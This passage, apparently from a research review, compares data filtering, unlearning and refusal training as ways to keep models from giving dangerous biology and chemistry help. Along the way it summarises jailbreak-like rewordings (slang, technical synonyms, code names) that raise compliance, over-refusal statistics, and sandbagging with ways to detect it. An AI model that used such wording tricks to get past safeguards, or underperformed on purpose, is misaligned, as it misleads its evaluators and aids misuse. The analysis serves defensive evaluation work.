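Comparisons between models from different developers could miss even a sizable effect of filtering, because developers differ so much in how they train their models to refuse. *BioTIER* (2026) tested refusals in biology and found that refusal rates for dangerous requests varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 leading models, most of which gave substantive answers to at least some of the requests. In a more recent comparison of 13 models, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its own model second, with a refusal score of only 64.6 percent. Meta reports both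 refusal and knowledge results for Muse Spark, but that model has too much biology knowledge to help answer this question.

Researchers could test this with the filtered models and the matching unfiltered one that O'Brien and colleagues released. They could give both kinds the same chat and refusal training, then run BioTIER, whose March 2026 version has 398 dangerous requests and 144 harmless ones. They could repeat the test with relevant abstracts in the prompt. The models would make poor assistants, but Rathi and Radford measured differences in refusal in models about a quarter of the size.

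### Refusal and retained knowledge in biology

The closest thing to such a test so far changes a model's knowledge after pretraining. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it must not give. Their method, token inoculation, further pretrains an existing model on threat-related biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions correctly when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so users should get refusals.

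For comparison, they trained another model on the same refusals without the hazardous answers and applied the unlearning method RMU to a third. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B when the models had to write out their answers. "Hazardous" questions come from WMDP-Bio, and "virology" questions are harmless ones from MMLU. An answer counts as containing actionable detail if at least one of three judging models found procedures, quantities or similar specifics in it.

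| Training | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: answered wrongly | Hazardous: actionable detail | Virology: refused | Virology: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Refusals only | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| RMU unlearning | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

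The model that had learned the hazardous answers refused fewer harmless questions than the model trained on refusals alone, but it also refused slightly fewer hazardous ones. These results come from a single run of each method, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Lee and colleagues also tried to vary how much the models knew by repeating the fine-tuning with between 30 and 100 percent of the hazardous answers correct and the rest wrong. Across 24 runs, models that gave more correct answers when the marker was present also tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate, and it links selectivity to how much each model ended up knowing, which the researchers influenced but didn't set. Training on wrong answers might also have made refusals less selective for reasons unrelated to knowledge, for example by making the examples harder to learn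 from.

All of these models began with good knowledge of the subject, since the original Qwen model answered 79.2 percent of the WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions correctly. Yet the model trained on refusals alone refused nearly half of the harmless virology questions. Its knowledge of the difference between hazardous and harmless virology was evidently not enough to make it refuse only hazardous requests. It also needed training to apply that knowledge when refusing. The baseline in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment had a similar weakness.

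If the trend held for a model with no knowledge of biological threats, that model would probably refuse too much. This agrees with the medical experiment, where the model that knew least learned to refuse requests across the whole field. At least for requests in plain technical language, neither result supports the critics' main fear, that ignorance makes a model comply with dangerous requests.

The results for RMU are more worrying for anyone relying on ignorance alone. The unlearned model almost never refused. It answered most of the hazardous questions wrongly, yet 13.8 percent of its answers contained actionable detail, about four times the rate for the model trained on refusals alone. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the rate was 38.7 percent. The judging models counted specifics whether or not they were correct, so some of this detail was probably false and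 would have misled an attacker. Some may also have come from knowledge that RMU failed to remove, which would not be present in a model pretrained on filtered data.

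## What models say about subjects they were never taught

The model that Lee and colleagues treated with RMU hardly ever refused, and most of its answers were wrong. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge and doesn't refuse, its response may be an admission of ignorance, an answer too vague to be wrong, a confabulation, or text that makes no sense. Any of these can leave a would-be poisoner without usable instructions, but their effects on everyone else differ greatly.

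### Free-text answers from the medical models

Rathi and Radford asked the chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models consumer health questions before training them to refuse. They published the answers to five randomly chosen questions. The table summarizes the filtered models' answers to three of them.

| Question | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do adults usually get botulism? | From germs in food such as *Salmonella*, or from fungal toxins | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | From cell division |
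| What is the treatment for an arterial thrombus? | Anticoagulants, anti-inflammatory drugs and physical therapy | Medication for an infection of the heart and liver | "Blood pressure relief" and monitoring |
| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | No direct answer, but a description of a rare genetic lack of insulin | Diet and exercise can correct diabetes | Yes, with therapy and empathy, and then no |

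Botulism usually comes from food that contains a bacterial toxin, an arterial thrombus is a blood clot, and diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that doctors treat with lasers or injections. The unfiltered baseline's answers about all three were roughly correct. The filtered models gave fifteen answers to the five questions, and none contained an admission of ignorance.

In place of the missing material, the models seem to have used subjects they were trained on. The filter's definition of medicine did not include psychology or wellness, which may be why bullying and therapy appear in answers about a toxin and an eye disease.

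Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, whether it was fluent English and whether it was factually correct. Rathi and Radford report in their main text that token filtering made answers four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct. In the figure caption, they give three times for relevance and coherence and up to twenty times for correctness. Both sets of figures show a large drop, but neither should be taken as precise. Document filtering had a milder effect, and none of the filters did much damage to answers on general subjects.

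An answer could pass the correctness test without addressing the question, as long as its statements were true. But the test gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so an answer that failed got no credit for a correct fragment. For example, the document-filtered model's answer about the thrombus is muddled, but it mentions anticoagulants, which are a real treatment for blood clots.

Some of the answers became repetitive, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria caused by "bacteria, bacteria, bacteria". This may be partly due to the model's small size. A larger filtered model would probably write more fluently about medicine without having more medical knowledge, which would make its mistakes harder to spot.

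### Gibberish from unlearned models

Models that lose their knowledge after pretraining often behave worse. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* made two models with about 3 billion parameters forget four topics, one at a time, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. It asked about each fact in many ways and counted the fact as revealed if any version of the question got the model to state it.

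| Unlearning method | Llama: gibberish | Llama: facts revealed | Ministral: gibberish | Ministral: facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 95% | 0.2% | 88% |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 38% | 94.1% | 6% |
| PDU | 79.6% | 33% | 58.0% | 15% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 14% | 73.2% | 4% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 29% | 12.8% | 36% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 3% | 0.0% | 3% |

Gibberish is a poor sign that a model has forgotten something. The Llama model treated with PDU wrote nonsense about four times out of five and still revealed a third of the facts. Coherent answers could be worse than nonsense, because some of the unlearned models made up scandals instead when the researchers asked about a widely reported incident in the singer Britney Spears's life.

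This happens because several of these methods only lower the old answer's probability without specifying what should replace it, so the probability may go to almost anything. RMU has a similar problem because it drives the model's activations toward a random vector, which has no particular meaning. *Beyond Forgetting* suggests that steering the activations toward a meaningful concept instead gives more coherent text. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) describes a method that brought models close to chance on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions while keeping their writing on those subjects more fluent than RMU did.

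Refusal doesn't appear by itself in unlearned models either. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports no refusals under any setting in answers to 400 questions about forgotten material. The answers degenerated instead. The model in *OBLIVIATE* (2025) responded to hazardous prompts with blanks, which can't mislead anyone.

Unlearning also damages a model's answers to harmless questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from 200 texts in the biology collection that accompanies WMDP and built harmless questions around them, 105 of which passed their checks. Unlearning with RMU raised the share of answers that received the lowest score, 1 out of 10, from zero to 45.7 percent, though it lowered the model's MMLU score by only about one point. The unlearned model could no longer explain coherently how virology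 relates to medicine and molecular biology.

Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7 percent on a second set of questions. They trained another model to find questions that made the unlearned model fail and kept only those that did, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

An unlearned model can perform worse on a subject than a filtered one while retaining more information about it. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method, to models that had trained on medical text. Their loss on such text rose to about three times that of a model trained with medical tokens removed, but it fell steeply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning on medical articles. The largest RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model to match the unfiltered baseline, so most of its medical knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

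### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a large open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the usual way of grading models makes the errors persist.

The argument about pretraining compares writing with sorting. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and someone sorts it by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least

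$$\text{err}\ \geq\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements sorted wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after pretraining.

For example, if a birthday never appeared in the training data and a model gives all 365 dates equal probability, it can't sort true from false, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is one half. With one right date, 364 wrong ones and $\delta=0$, the bound on the error rate is $1-1/364$, or about 99.7 percent, almost exactly the error rate of blind guessing.

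The bound allows a model to avoid errors by always answering "I don't know," but such a model would match its training text very poorly, because people who write about a subject seldom say they know nothing about it. Kalai and colleagues also find that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Filtering moves many technical facts toward this situation, since a fact that appeared in forty papers may afterward appear once or not at all.

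Later training could correct the habit, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average, so guessing always pays. With a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer, it pays only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A three-point penalty for wrong answers would make guessing worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

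Chat training may make a filtered model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. If the chat data includes confident answers on the filtered subject, the model learns some new facts but also learns to sound sure about a subject it mostly doesn't know. A developer who filters the pretraining data therefore has good reason to filter the chat data as well.

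### Internal signals of familiarity

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the idea that better incentives would solve the problem. It argues that nothing inside a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, corresponds to ignorance, because rare information and missing information both appear as weak statistical patterns. On this view, a model can learn to write "I don't know" only in contexts similar to those where it has seen that answer before.

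The strong version of this claim looks wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the score $z$ of the likeliest first token of an answer with that of the likeliest first token of an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

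In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher $\Delta$ about 81 percent of the time on average. The models therefore had some internal signal of whether a question was answerable. Yet $\Delta$ favored answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to typically about 5 percent of the models' components. Those that favored answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the result.

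The test questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary context, so nobody could have answered them. The signal may be weaker for a question about nerve agents, which has an answer that a model trained on filtered data doesn't know.

Tests with unfamiliar names come closer to the case of a subject the model was never taught. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested a model with questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One direction in the activations separated invented names from real ones almost seven times as widely as random directions did on average. But this same direction made the words that begin a refusal less likely, which pushed the model toward making up an answer. The model also gave a probability of about 99 percent to starting its answer with "Nor", repeated from the invented name.

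Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. Turning it up strongly made the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this and then set the feature only to values it takes on real questions. Copying its value from a question about an unfamiliar name into a matching question about a familiar one barely increased the model's tendency to decline. The feature can cause refusals when pushed far beyond its normal range, but it seems to contribute little to them in ordinary use. Other representations of familiarity had larger effects, which differed between Gemma and Llama.

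This helps to explain how the medical models, before refusal training, could register unfamiliar text and still write confidently about it.

### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

JensUn++, the method with no gibberish in the table above, trains a model to answer questions about the forgotten topics the way it already answered questions about things that don't exist. For Llama, that meant saying it was "unable to verify this information". After the training, the Llama model's score on questions about other subjects fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 percent.

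Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide whether a model should answer, based on the activity of the components they had identified, without changing the model's parameters. The network's decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The improvement carried over to datasets the network hadn't been trained on. A developer could try this on a hazard-filtered model, and the training examples would need only questions, not hazardous answers.

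Current models differ widely in how they respond to questions about unfamiliar subjects. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well models recognized named people and projects. One group of models often answered "unknown", while another always produced a confident biography. Two models with equally little knowledge of a weapon could therefore respond to the same question very differently, depending on how their developers trained them.

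However, whether a model admits ignorance can depend on surface cues. In one experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a model made to forget the Challenger disaster with RMU broke down whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, even in questions about spelling, but was unaffected by "challenger" in lower case. A model that admits ignorance only when a prompt contains a poison's usual name would probably go back to guessing when a user described the poison in other words.

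### Who a wrong answer harms

The best argument for confabulation is that it wastes a misuser's time. Someone who follows a made-up recipe may spend weeks and money on it before giving up, whereas a refusal would have sent him straight to another source. But a wrong instruction for heating or mixing chemicals could injure him or his neighbors. The formula for harmful help, $H=m\times u$, omits this harm because it counts only useful answers.

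Honest users far outnumber poisoners, and fluent errors are worse for honest users than gibberish. A person with a blood clot who reads that the clot is an infection may ask for the wrong treatment, but nobody would act on a paragraph that repeats the word "bacteria". An admission of ignorance is clearly best for honest users, and it reduces security little because it gives a misuser no more than a refusal would.

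A mostly wrong answer can also contain something useful. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had supposedly forgotten which language an author writes in. The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, which looked like success, but the model still answered that she writes mainly in English.

A correct fragment is less useful if the reader can't tell it from the errors around it. Repeating the question may help, since guesses tend to change between attempts, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did, while information the model has learned is more likely to recur. This doesn't always work, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Still, an evaluator who samples each question only once will probably underestimate what a patient misuser could extract.

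Vague answers are the least troublesome. *ReLearn* (2025) argues that a well-unlearned model should behave as if it had never encountered the forgotten material. If asked how fans can contact a certain person, for example, it should ideally say that they can use conventional electronic communication, without giving the email address. But Rathi and Radford's models, which really had encountered very little medicine, mostly made things up, so a developer who wants vague, harmless answers would have to train the model to give them.

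### Telling refusal from inability

Many scoring methods don't distinguish between answers that a safety evaluator needs to tell apart. The judge in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) rates how meaningful an answer is from 0 to 10 and gives clear refusals 9 or 10. The scale penalizes gibberish, as intended, but a refusal and a full recipe could both get top marks.

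Che and Li had a language model sort answers into six categories: substantive answers, explicit refusals, objections that the name or premise is invalid, expressions of uncertainty, claims of inability, and everything else. On 574 answers that two people had also labeled, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 in identifying whether the tested model had declined to answer for any reason. Che and Li then combined refusals, objections, uncertainty and claimed inability into one measure, which suited their purpose. Someone testing a hazard-filtered model should keep these categories separate and split the substantive answers by whether they contain correct, usable detail.

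Even careful labels can't show why a model answered badly. It may not know the right answer, or it may know it and deliberately give a wrong one, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can better distinguish the two by giving the model a multiple-choice test on the same facts and measuring how quickly it improves when they fine-tune it on the subject.

| Likely explanation | Written answer | Multiple-choice score | Improvement with fine-tuning |
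|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with knowledge | Declines | Above chance if it answers | Fast |
| Refusal without knowledge | Declines | Near chance | Slow |
| Inability, admitted | Admits ignorance | Near chance | Slow |
| Inability, concealed by guessing | Fluent but wrong, often different each time | Near chance | Slow |
| Knowledge suppressed by unlearning | Often gibberish or blank | Near or below chance | Fast |
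| Deliberate underperformance | Fluent but wrong | Near or below chance | Probably fast |

A score well below chance can be a sign of hidden knowledge, as with the unlearned Qwen3-VL model that scored 1.67 percent. On 100 questions with four options each, blind guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times 0.25\times 0.75}\approx 4.3.$$

A score of 12 would be three standard deviations below the 25 expected from guessing, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. A model that deliberately underperformed with more skill would aim for 25, and only the fine-tuning would expose it. To make sure the fine-tuning doesn't just teach the answers, the evaluator should train on some facts and test on others, and compare the model's improvement with that of a model known to have been trained on filtered data.

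Rapid improvement shows that the model already had the knowledge, but not why it did not show it earlier. An unlearned model and a sandbagging one could produce the same results on all three measures, so the evaluator also needs to know how the developer trained the model.

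## Tests with disguised wording: euphemisms, code names and rare synonyms

The unlearned model that broke down over "Challenger" but not "challenger" was reacting to spelling, and refusals can similarly depend on wording. A model that relies on surface cues refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words and answers harmful ones that don't.

Suppose a model refuses a request exactly when it contains such a cue, and the cue appears in a share $a$ of harmful requests and a share $b$ of harmless ones. The gap between its two refusal rates, which is the score $J$ from the medical experiment, is then

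$$J=a-b.$$

If 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones contain the cue, $J$ is 0.8, which looks good. If people then reword the harmful requests so that only 30 percent contain it, $J$ falls to 0.2, even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. They tested three models on both sets. For two of the models, they also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The table gives the results for the harmless questions.

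| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Llama 2 did worst on questions about violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of these 25 questions and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues note that it mostly recognized the setting and refused anyway. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals across all the harmless questions from 38 to 14 percent without changing what the model had learned, so ignorance can't explain most of them. The team blames "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Mistral 7B without a safety prompt rarely refused harmless questions, but it also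 complied with more of the harmful requests than any other model. GPT-4 had the best balance and refused all but one of the harmful questions.

Developers have since reduced over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), the over-refusal test that Meta used for Muse Spark, confirmed that Llama 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than earlier Llama models. But *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) presents 450,000 harmless prompts, generated to target the weaknesses of particular models. It would be hard to produce so many if over-refusal had disappeared, though prompts designed to provoke refusals can't show how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

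In biology, the differences between models are still enormous. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in sets of three. The tasks in a set are the same except for the target, which is a harmless human protein in one version and a protein linked to moderate or high biological risk in the others. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Since the three risk levels have equal numbers of tasks, a model that refused 94.6 percent overall must have refused at least

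$$3\times 94.6-200=83.8\ \text{percent}$$

of the tasks about harmless human proteins.

Weidener and colleagues also compared the models by $J$. Grok 4.20 had the highest, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had a $J$ 65 percent lower than earlier versions and did no better on the riskiest tasks, so it presumably refused more of the harmless ones.

However, a model with a high $J$ on this test may still be relying on surface cues. One high-risk task printed in the paper labels its target in parentheses as a toxin and a "select agent", the US legal term for certain tightly regulated pathogens and toxins, so a model could react to the label alone. *BioTIER* takes more precautions against this. Its 15 expert writers varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, and deliberately obscured the type of organism in some of them.

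### Three reasons for missing a harmful request

Suppose that the users of a forum refer to tarvelin, the invented beetle poison, as "lamp oil". A model might answer a harmful question about "lamp oil" for any of three reasons:

- Unknown name: the model never learned that these users mean tarvelin.
- Untrained wording: the model could explain the code if someone asked, but its refusal training used only the poison's ordinary name.
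- Ambiguous wording: the question fits real lamp oil just as well, so even a toxicologist who knew the code couldn't tell which one the user meant.

A failure to refuse supports the argument that a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it only if the model didn't know the name. More knowledge would not help with the other two reasons, which can also affect an unfiltered model. To find out which reason applies, an evaluator can separately ask the model what the term means on that forum and whether the substance is dangerous, and can ask experts to classify the original request. If the model explains the term correctly but still answers the harmful question, it failed to use knowledge it had.

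### Wording that refusal training did not cover

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe instructions on 44 subjects, from harassment to fraud. They reworded each instruction in twenty ways, including in technical terms and in slang, and measured how often eight models complied.

| Model | Original wording | Technical terms | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 49% | 42% |
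| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 32% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 45% | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 35% | 14% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 48% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 76% | 68% |

Technical terms raised compliance in every model, by 8 to 19 points. The effect of slang ranged from a drop of 11 points to a rise of 12. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference is about three points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

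Xie and colleagues counted an answer as compliance only if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the unsafe request. The models must therefore have understood the technical wording fairly well, which suggests that they usually complied because their refusal training hadn't covered that wording, not because they didn't know a name. This inference is uncertain because a model can give useful advice without recognizing the danger, as in the example of the beetle's wing cases. Also, a fairly small language model judged the answers and may have rated technical-sounding ones as more substantial than they were.

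Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *SoSBench* around hazards that take scientific knowledge to recognize. They collected terms from laws and safety regulations and added synonyms from scientific databases. They then instructed a language model to write requests that used these terms but avoided alarming words. The resulting test has 3,000 requests in six subjects. Among 26 models, the share of answers that violated a safety policy ranged from 10.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 87.8 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. It was 20.4 percent for GPT-5 and 50.3 percent for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero on AdvBench, an older set of more openly harmful requests.

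These rates are probably higher than a random sample of such requests would give, because the team kept only material that drew a harmful answer from at least one of three weaker models. The test also has no plain-language versions of the same requests, so the disguised wording may not be the only reason GPT-4.1 did so much worse on it than on AdvBench.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave violating answers to 42.7 percent of the study's requests without extended reasoning and to 14.1 percent with it. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate fell from 23.7 to 10.6 percent. Extended reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so these models probably had enough knowledge to recognize many of the hazards they missed when they answered immediately.

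Jiang and colleagues also applied the unlearning method RMU to two older models. In one, Mixtral 8x7B, the share of violating answers on biology fell from 79.2 to 57.2 percent, while the rates in the other five subjects changed by no more than about three points. If losing knowledge mainly weakened recognition, the biology rate should have risen. But the drop after RMU may reflect incoherent answers more than refusals.

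A model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings don't always match closely, so an unusual wording might register as harmful without triggering a refusal.

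### Names that the model does not know

*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with questions built from about 1,700 chemicals and 500 templates. On yes-or-no questions about the chemicals' hazards and safe handling, even GPT-4o did little better than guessing. When requests for synthesis instructions used other names for the chemicals, the models gave more unsafe answers, but those answers tended to be lower in quality. In the formula $H=m\times u$, the miss rate $m$ rose and usefulness $u$ fell, so the amount of harmful help $H$ could have risen or fallen.

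Han and colleagues suspect that the models had learned too little about the substitute names. Technical names are rare in web text, and tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split them into fragments of only four to six characters. However, the paper's main text describes replacing common names with less familiar scientific ones, while an appendix refers to widely used synonyms, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from rarity.

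Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, isolated the effect of the name by asking seven models harmless questions about 896 approved drugs. They gave each drug by its common name, by its systematic chemical name (aspirin's, for example, is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid), and as a line of symbols describing its structure. When the models were asked what condition a drug treats, their accuracy ranged from 22.5 to 43.5 percent with the common name, 0.1 to 9.5 percent with the systematic name, and 0.9 to 3.7 percent with the structure.

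Part of the gap arises because the models don't know which drug a structure represents. Qwen2-72B, the largest model, could give the common name from the structure for only 7 of the 896 drugs, and a 14-billion-parameter model specialized in chemistry could do so for 62. But even for those 62 drugs, the chemistry model gave the right medical use for 25 when the question contained the common name and for 2 when it contained the structure. A model that can't give a drug's use from its structure may therefore know both the drug's name and its use but fail to connect them.

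These models were unfiltered, so hazard-filtered models are not the only ones that miss a substance under a rare name. Filtering could make the problem worse, because the documents that list a poison's rare names are often technical papers of the kind a blocklist removes. But a rare name might also make a filtered model more likely to refuse, if unfamiliar tokens trigger its refusals, as they seemed to in the token-removal model. Saadi and Wang measured recall, not refusal, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

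A code made of ordinary words contains no unfamiliar terms, and content moderators have dealt with such codes for years. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) divides the problem into two tasks. Detection means finding the words that forum users substitute for words on a target list, such as the names of illegal drugs. Identification means working out which target a substitute refers to, for example that "weed" means marijuana. Detection alone is enough for a moderator to hold a post for review, so a safeguard can be useful without knowing exactly what a word means. But detection requires the target list and a large collection of posts, which a chatbot doesn't get from a single question.

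Research on drug slang gives the critics of filtering some support. In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025), further pretraining on drug discussions considerably improved a model's ability to detect slang. Word representations from a standard language model that knew too little about the subject could hinder detection. A model that relied on written instructions flagged words indiscriminately, so many of its detections were wrong. Text about a subject evidently helps a model recognize that subject in disguise. But the helpful text was conversation about drugs, which a developer could keep while removing papers on how to make them.

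Dog whistles are expressions that sound innocent to most people but have a second, often hateful meaning for insiders, such as "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish". Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, found that GPT-3's ability to identify and explain them varied widely with the type of expression and the group it targeted. Harmful posts that contained them also escaped toxicity detectors. Newly coined expressions are a harder test because no model, filtered or unfiltered, can have learned them in pretraining, though an unfiltered model may be better at guessing their meaning from context. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) reports that researchers had studied such new expressions only on a small scale.

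### Words that also have an innocent meaning

Even a complete dictionary of codes would leave some requests unclear, because a coded word can also have an ordinary meaning. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually means the bean but which some people use to mock a man as weak and effeminate. A model has to decide from context which meaning applies, and a short message may not provide enough context.

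Some scientific requests are ambiguous even when they are worded in exact technical language. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of an antidote, so experts might well disagree about whether a model should refuse some of the high-risk tasks in *RefusalBench*. The separate parts of a divided task can be just as ambiguous. In these cases, a model's failure to refuse isn't evidence that it lacked knowledge, because someone with all the relevant knowledge might have made the same decision.

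### Looking up names

The simplest remedy for an unknown name is to look it up. When Saadi and Wang added a drug's common name to the description of its structure, six models recovered between 91.8 and 99.4 percent of the accuracy they had lost. A developer could have a program look up each chemical in a request and pass its common name to the model, with a hazard label from a public database. The label would restore some of a filtered model's concept-level knowledge without restoring any operational knowledge.

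It is less certain that better identification would lead to better refusals. In a small trial by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions about chemical properties more accurately when it could use Google Search and Wikipedia, but it also failed more often to finish within the step limit. They didn't test whether it refused dangerous requests more often.

Lookup also adds a step to every request, and matching names is difficult. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a molecule can have several valid systematic names. The program therefore has to use existing software to convert each name to a structure before comparing it with the database. Brand names cause the opposite problem, because unrelated drugs can share one. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a system that, for this reason,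 had to search only for drugs that treat illnesses of the nervous system. A safeguard that looked up every possible match would raise false alarms about harmless products.

A chemical database also doesn't list a forum's private slang. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the lookup program, so this remedy mainly suits companies that run the model on their own servers.

### Restating the request

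A developer could have the model restate each request in plain words and then judge the restatement. This might make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which a model might refuse because of the word "kill". Restating it as a question about stopping a computer program would remove that word. Restating a harmful request written in technical language would bring it closer to the wording that the model learned to refuse.

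The two Claude models improved with extended reasoning, which makes it plausible that restating a request before judging it would help, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this directly. The method should work best for wording that a model understands but wasn't trained to refuse. A model that doesn't know a name can't translate it, and a filtered model might make up a meaning and judge the request by that, just as one of the medical models explained botulism as a result of bullying. Restating also requires more computation for every request, and it can lose the one detail that made a request harmful or harmless.

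### Training on more wordings

Including technical names, slang and indirect questions in refusal training adds no computation to each answer, and the benefit stays with the model wherever it runs, at least until someone fine-tunes it again. The drawback is over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* warns that when developers strengthen safety training to catch more harmful prompts, a model may also refuse many more harmless ones that resemble them. Developers can counter this by pairing each new harmful wording with a harmless request that uses the same words.

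Like the refusals about tarvelin, the additional examples would restore some of a filtered model's concept-level knowledge. Developers would have to keep adding examples as people invent new names.

Saadi and Wang propose a different kind of training that teaches a model to respond to a drug's chemical structure as it already responds to the drug's common name. This substantially improved recall from structures in all seven models, without any lookup. But if a developer used this training for hazardous substances, it could also make any dangerous knowledge left in the model easier to reach through the structure. The training examples would have to teach the model to refuse requests that give the structure, as it already refuses those that use the common name.

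Ambiguous requests remain difficult with all of these methods. A model can ask what the user is trying to do, which helps an honest user with little inconvenience, but someone planning misuse can lie.

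## Tests and cases in which a harmful task is divided into harmless-looking parts

Decomposition means dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A model can help with one part without any sign of what the part is for, because the harm lies in the combination or in the user's purpose.

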